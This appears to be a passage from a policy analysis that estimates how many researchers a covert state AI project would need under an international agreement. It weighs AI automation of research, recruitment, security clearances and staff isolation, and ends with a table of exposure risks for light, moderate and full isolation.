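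The leading American companies are much larger. Anthropic's IPO prospectus reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last 12 months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue over the 12 months, which include those nine, must be at least $33 billion, so the company averaged at least 5,000 employees. Many of them presumably sell products or support customers, so the total is a poor guide to how many researchers a secret project would need.

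### AI systems as substitutes for staff

A project could need fewer people if AI systems did more of the research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked without humans.

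The figure is Anthropic's own, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

The 26 percent figure also measures a share of the work, not a reduction in staff. Even if supervision took no time, handing 26 percent of the work to AI would only cut a team of 300 to 222. AI also speeds up work that people still lead, so the total reduction could be larger.

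METR estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A project could use such a speedup to finish sooner or to keep the old pace with fewer people. It is hard to say how many fewer, because progress also depends on computing power.

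METR had access to internal data and staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Employees gave a far higher estimate in informal polls, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

People still matter most for the hardest decisions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But AI may be catching up. In an internal Anthropic test, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to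 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If that happened, a state could staff a covert project with people its security service had known for years. But when one part of a job speeds up, the slower parts still limit the overall pace, and human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI could do all the engineering, people would still lead such projects, oversee the AI systems and maintain the data centers.

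AI systems also run on the chips that an agreement would track. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A covert project that replaced people with agents would have fewer potential whistleblowers but more hardware to hide. This constraint would be weaker if the agreement let states keep using existing models for ordinary research.

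Treaty partners would have trouble knowing how small a team to look for, because that depends on how much AI research has been automated. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that evidence on this automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### Proposals for a guarded national project

Some Americans want their government to build advanced AI under tight security. A commission that advises Congress on China has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what such a project would need, based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and intelligence officers. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security.

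Harris and Harris propose a new data center with security built in from the start. Investigators would examine each employee's family and travel history in detail, then monitor their communications, and staff might have to hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris admit this would slow research and frustrate researchers. They think falling behind China because of burdensome security would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft, so they also want the government to support software that makes secure work less inconvenient.

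Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would sooner join a startup than move to a remote site in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a study at the research institute RAND on protecting AI models from theft, replied that even the study's highest security level wouldn't require a whole organization to work in secure rooms. Most staff don't need to read the model's weights, so the strictest rules would affect only the small groups who do.

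Nevo's answer is convincing for a project that the public knows about. The national project that Harris and Harris describe would keep its work secret, but not its existence. They published the proposal, and they expect the project to need a data center drawing about a gigawatt of power, which is hard to hide. Such a project could advertise jobs, and staff could tell their families whom they worked for.

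A covert project would have to isolate more than the people with access to the weights, because even an engineer who only cleans data could recognize and reveal the violation. Ball's objection therefore applies more to a covert project than to the public one he was discussing.

An agreement would weaken his objection in another way, because no startup could legally do frontier work either. A secret project might then be the only place where researchers could keep building more capable systems, much as weapons designers have few lawful employers. Engineers who cared more about pay or location could still find ordinary AI jobs.

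### Asking and ordering

If engineers can refuse to join a secret program, the state has to tell each person it approaches something about it. If one in three accepted, recruiters would have to approach 900 people to fill 300 posts, and the 600 who refused would be free to talk about the offer. Recruiters could say very little at first, but candidates with good alternatives are unlikely to accept a job without knowing where it is or what it is for.

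Engineers who accepted could later resign or sue. Harris and Harris want an executive order that would let AI companies dismiss people who fail security checks without being sued for wrongful termination, so they evidently expect lawsuits. A lawsuit would cost any project money, and it could also expose a covert one, although courts sometimes hear secret matters behind closed doors.

Isolating AI engineers is easier for a state that restricts exit. China already requires some leading AI staff to get approval for foreign travel. In 2025, DeepSeek employees who worked on its models reportedly had to surrender their passports, though it wasn't clear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, said that China had done well at bringing talent home but that "these might be one way journeys", according to Information Age's *China restricts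 travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

Stopping engineers from leaving the country is a much milder measure than ordering them to work at a closed site. None of these reports describes China assigning AI engineers to a secret project against their will. China could probably do so, as the Soviet Union did with aircraft designers, but engineers at private companies have other employers inside the country and are used to choosing between them. Engineers forced to join would also have a reason to betray the project.

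### Foreign-born staff and clearances

An American project would have trouble using many of the researchers it wanted. An unnamed senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of such laboratories' researchers were foreign-born and that many were Chinese citizens, though this is one person's estimate. AI Frontiers reports that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. That figure is based on where people took their first degree and includes some who work in China, so it doesn't measure the share at American companies.

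A standard US background check can take months or years, partly because investigators may interview friends and relatives. It takes longer and is less reliable when most of those people live in a country that won't cooperate. If we assume that half of 300 suitable candidates are foreign-born and that only a quarter of those could get clearances in time, the project would have about 188 people instead of 300.

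Harris and Harris would expand Limited Access Authorization, a program that lets American national laboratories give some foreigners access to secret work. They also want a faster clearance process that uses more public and commercial data. They worry most that the Chinese government can pressure researchers through relatives in China, and sources who had worked in intelligence told them that these researchers include some US citizens of Chinese origin. Outsiders can't verify most of these accounts. Suspecting people because of their ancestry also does harm, as the American weapons laboratories found in 1999.

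China would lose fewer domestic candidates to citizenship rules, because most researchers at its companies are Chinese. Its main loss would be the Chinese researchers who work in the United States and might not come home for a project they could never leave.

### Whether isolated researchers would keep up

AI methods change within months, so a team without outside contacts could fall behind. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris use this to show how easily secrets leak, but it also suggests that an isolated team could miss such an insight because its members couldn't talk to outside experts. Insights of that size are presumably rare, and the tenfold figure is the interviewees' belief, not a measurement.

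An isolated team could still read outside research without contributing to it. That research includes the three efficiency techniques from DeepSeek that Harris and Harris use as their example. AI may also replace some of the help researchers used to get from a paper's author. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test 15 months later. Rerunning existing code is much easier than working out what a paper omits, but having AI do it would save an isolated team some time.

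How much an isolated team could learn from reading depends on what outsiders are still allowed to study. If an agreement stopped most frontier research, the team would have little new to read, but its rivals would have stopped too, so it could get ahead even while working slowly. If companies legally kept doing research but published little of it, the team would miss much more, because many ideas would spread only through conversation and people changing jobs.

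A project of 300 people could also avoid most of the harm of compartmentalization by letting everyone on site talk freely with each other. China's bomb designers in Qinghai and Gansu show that isolated specialists can do excellent work in terrible conditions, at least when they have a clear goal and first claim on the country's resources.

Reluctant staff would be a harder problem, as they are in any compelled research. Officials could check whether a new model does better than the old one on the same tests. But AI experiments often fail for innocent reasons, so someone deliberately working slowly would have plenty of excuses.

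### Reasons to leave and reasons to talk

In the leak model, a group of 300 has a 1 to 51 percent chance of exposure over ten years, depending on how discreet its members are. AI engineers may be less discreet than most because many of them think their own technology is dangerous.

After METR's assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). He argues that the report shouldn't have surprised anyone, because people with inside information had been warning the public all along. His account is poor evidence of what the average engineer thinks, because he is very alarmed and calmer insiders have less reason to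 speak.

Engineers in a covert project might have a stronger reason to talk than the people he describes. They would know that their government was breaking an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe that could kill their own families. A Soviet weapons designer, by contrast, could tell himself that the bomb protected his family from the Americans.

The state could try to select people who didn't share these fears. It could also tell recruits that the other parties were cheating. Ken Alibek believed this about the United States while he helped run the Soviet biological weapons program. Fear of AI also doesn't always stop people from building it. Some of the leading companies began with the argument that someone would develop the technology anyway and that careful people should do it first. The state could make the same argument to its recruits.

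Confidentiality rules alone don't seem to stop worried researchers from talking. Dozens spoke to Harris and Harris, even though, according to one former researcher, the companies were trying to crack down on people suspected of talking to the government. But these researchers mostly risked their jobs. A Chinese engineer in a secret state project could go to prison, and relatives might lose permission to travel, so the openness of American staff is weak evidence of what that engineer would do.

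Monitoring can make some kinds of disclosure harder. AI Frontiers reports that after Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks and watched its staff for unusual behavior. Such measures help prevent someone from copying thousands of files, but are much less effective at preventing an engineer from describing a building to a foreign diplomat in a single meeting.

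### Whether anyone would notice they were gone

If 10,000 people worldwide are capable of frontier AI research, a project of 300 would take 3 percent of them. It would take a larger share of its own country's researchers, because all 300 would come from there. A project that wanted the best would also take many of the well-known researchers, and their former colleagues would ask what had happened to them.

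The missing engineers would be hardest to notice at the start of an agreement, when thousands of people would lose or change jobs because their work had become illegal. Investigators would struggle to pick out 300 unexplained moves among so many. After a year or two, most people would have settled into new jobs, and the missing engineers would be easier to notice.

Staff who kept their public jobs and homes wouldn't be missing. But they would see friends and former colleagues every week, so the state would give up most of the protection that isolation offers.

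The project's computers would create a separate risk. Scher and Thiergart think a violator might split a large training run among several sites, perhaps with about 5,000 chips each. They believe tracking chips would work better for inspectors than searching for secret data centers. But using more sites would require more technicians, who would live in more places and have more neighbors.

Interfering with the inspectors' equipment would involve still more people. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people inside a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. The insiders could therefore far outnumber the research team, even if AI did most of the research.

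### A project of 300 people

A thought experiment can show how these risks trade off against each other. In it, a state plans a covert project that 300 people in an open laboratory could finish in two years, and it can choose one of three levels of isolation.

- Light: staff live at home, report foreign trips and may not discuss the project.
- Moderate: they work in a secure building without phones and need permission to go abroad, but live in an ordinary city.
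- Full: they live with their families in a closed town, officials control their communications, and they can't resign.

Most drawbacks grow with the level of isolation. Recruits would want more pay, and the state would have to supply housing and schools in a closed town. Output per person would probably fall, because staff would lose outside contacts and spend more time on security procedures. Long hours might hide the drop for a few months. Morale would probably fall too, although families and good housing would help, and staff in a closed town would not have to lie to their neighbors. Turnover might be higher under moderate isolation than under light isolation, as people got tired of the rules, but it would drop almost to zero under full isolation because nobody could leave.

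Two of the leak rates assumed in the table have some basis in history, and the other assumptions are guesses. The rate for light isolation is close to the highest that Grimes found, and the rate for moderate isolation is close to that of the known spies at Los Alamos.

| | Light | Moderate | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person compared with an open laboratory (assumed) | 90% | 80% | 60% |
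| Time to finish (calculated) | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Yearly chance that one member reveals the project (assumed) | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Chance that any member reveals it before the end (calculated) | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| Chance that absences reveal it (assumed) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of exposure in either way (calculated) | 16% | 14% | 22% |

With these numbers, full isolation is the most likely to expose the project, even though its staff almost never talk. This result depends heavily on the assumed 20 percent chance that a closed town full of missing specialists gives the project away. If that chance were 5 percent, full isolation would have the lowest total risk, about 7 percent. It would be less risky than moderate isolation whenever the chance was below about 11 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, which would depend on how hard other states were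 looking.

The leak rate can also change the answer. If staff were a tenth as likely to leak at every level, the total risk would be about 3 percent under light isolation, 6 percent under moderate and 20 percent under full. Isolation would then mostly add risk, because staff would be unlikely to leak even without it.

Productivity matters much less for secrecy. If staff under full isolation worked as well as those under light isolation, the project would finish more than a year earlier, but its chance of exposure would fall only from 22 to 21 percent. Finishing earlier could still be very valuable to the state for other reasons.

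The calculation leaves out the chips, which inspectors might find even if the staff kept the secret. It also leaves out support workers. If 300 technicians, guards and suppliers knew about the project and were as likely to talk as the researchers, the risk under moderate isolation would rise from 14 to 21 percent.

Its most unrealistic assumption is that nobody leaves. Suppose that under moderate isolation 15 percent of the researchers resigned each year, a rate between those that SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end, about 110 former members would be outside the project's control. If each had a 1 percent chance of telling a treaty partner before the project finished, the chance that at least one would tell is about two in three. A state that can forbid resignation avoids this risk, but to enforce the ban it may have to confine people in a way that makes their absence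 noticeable.
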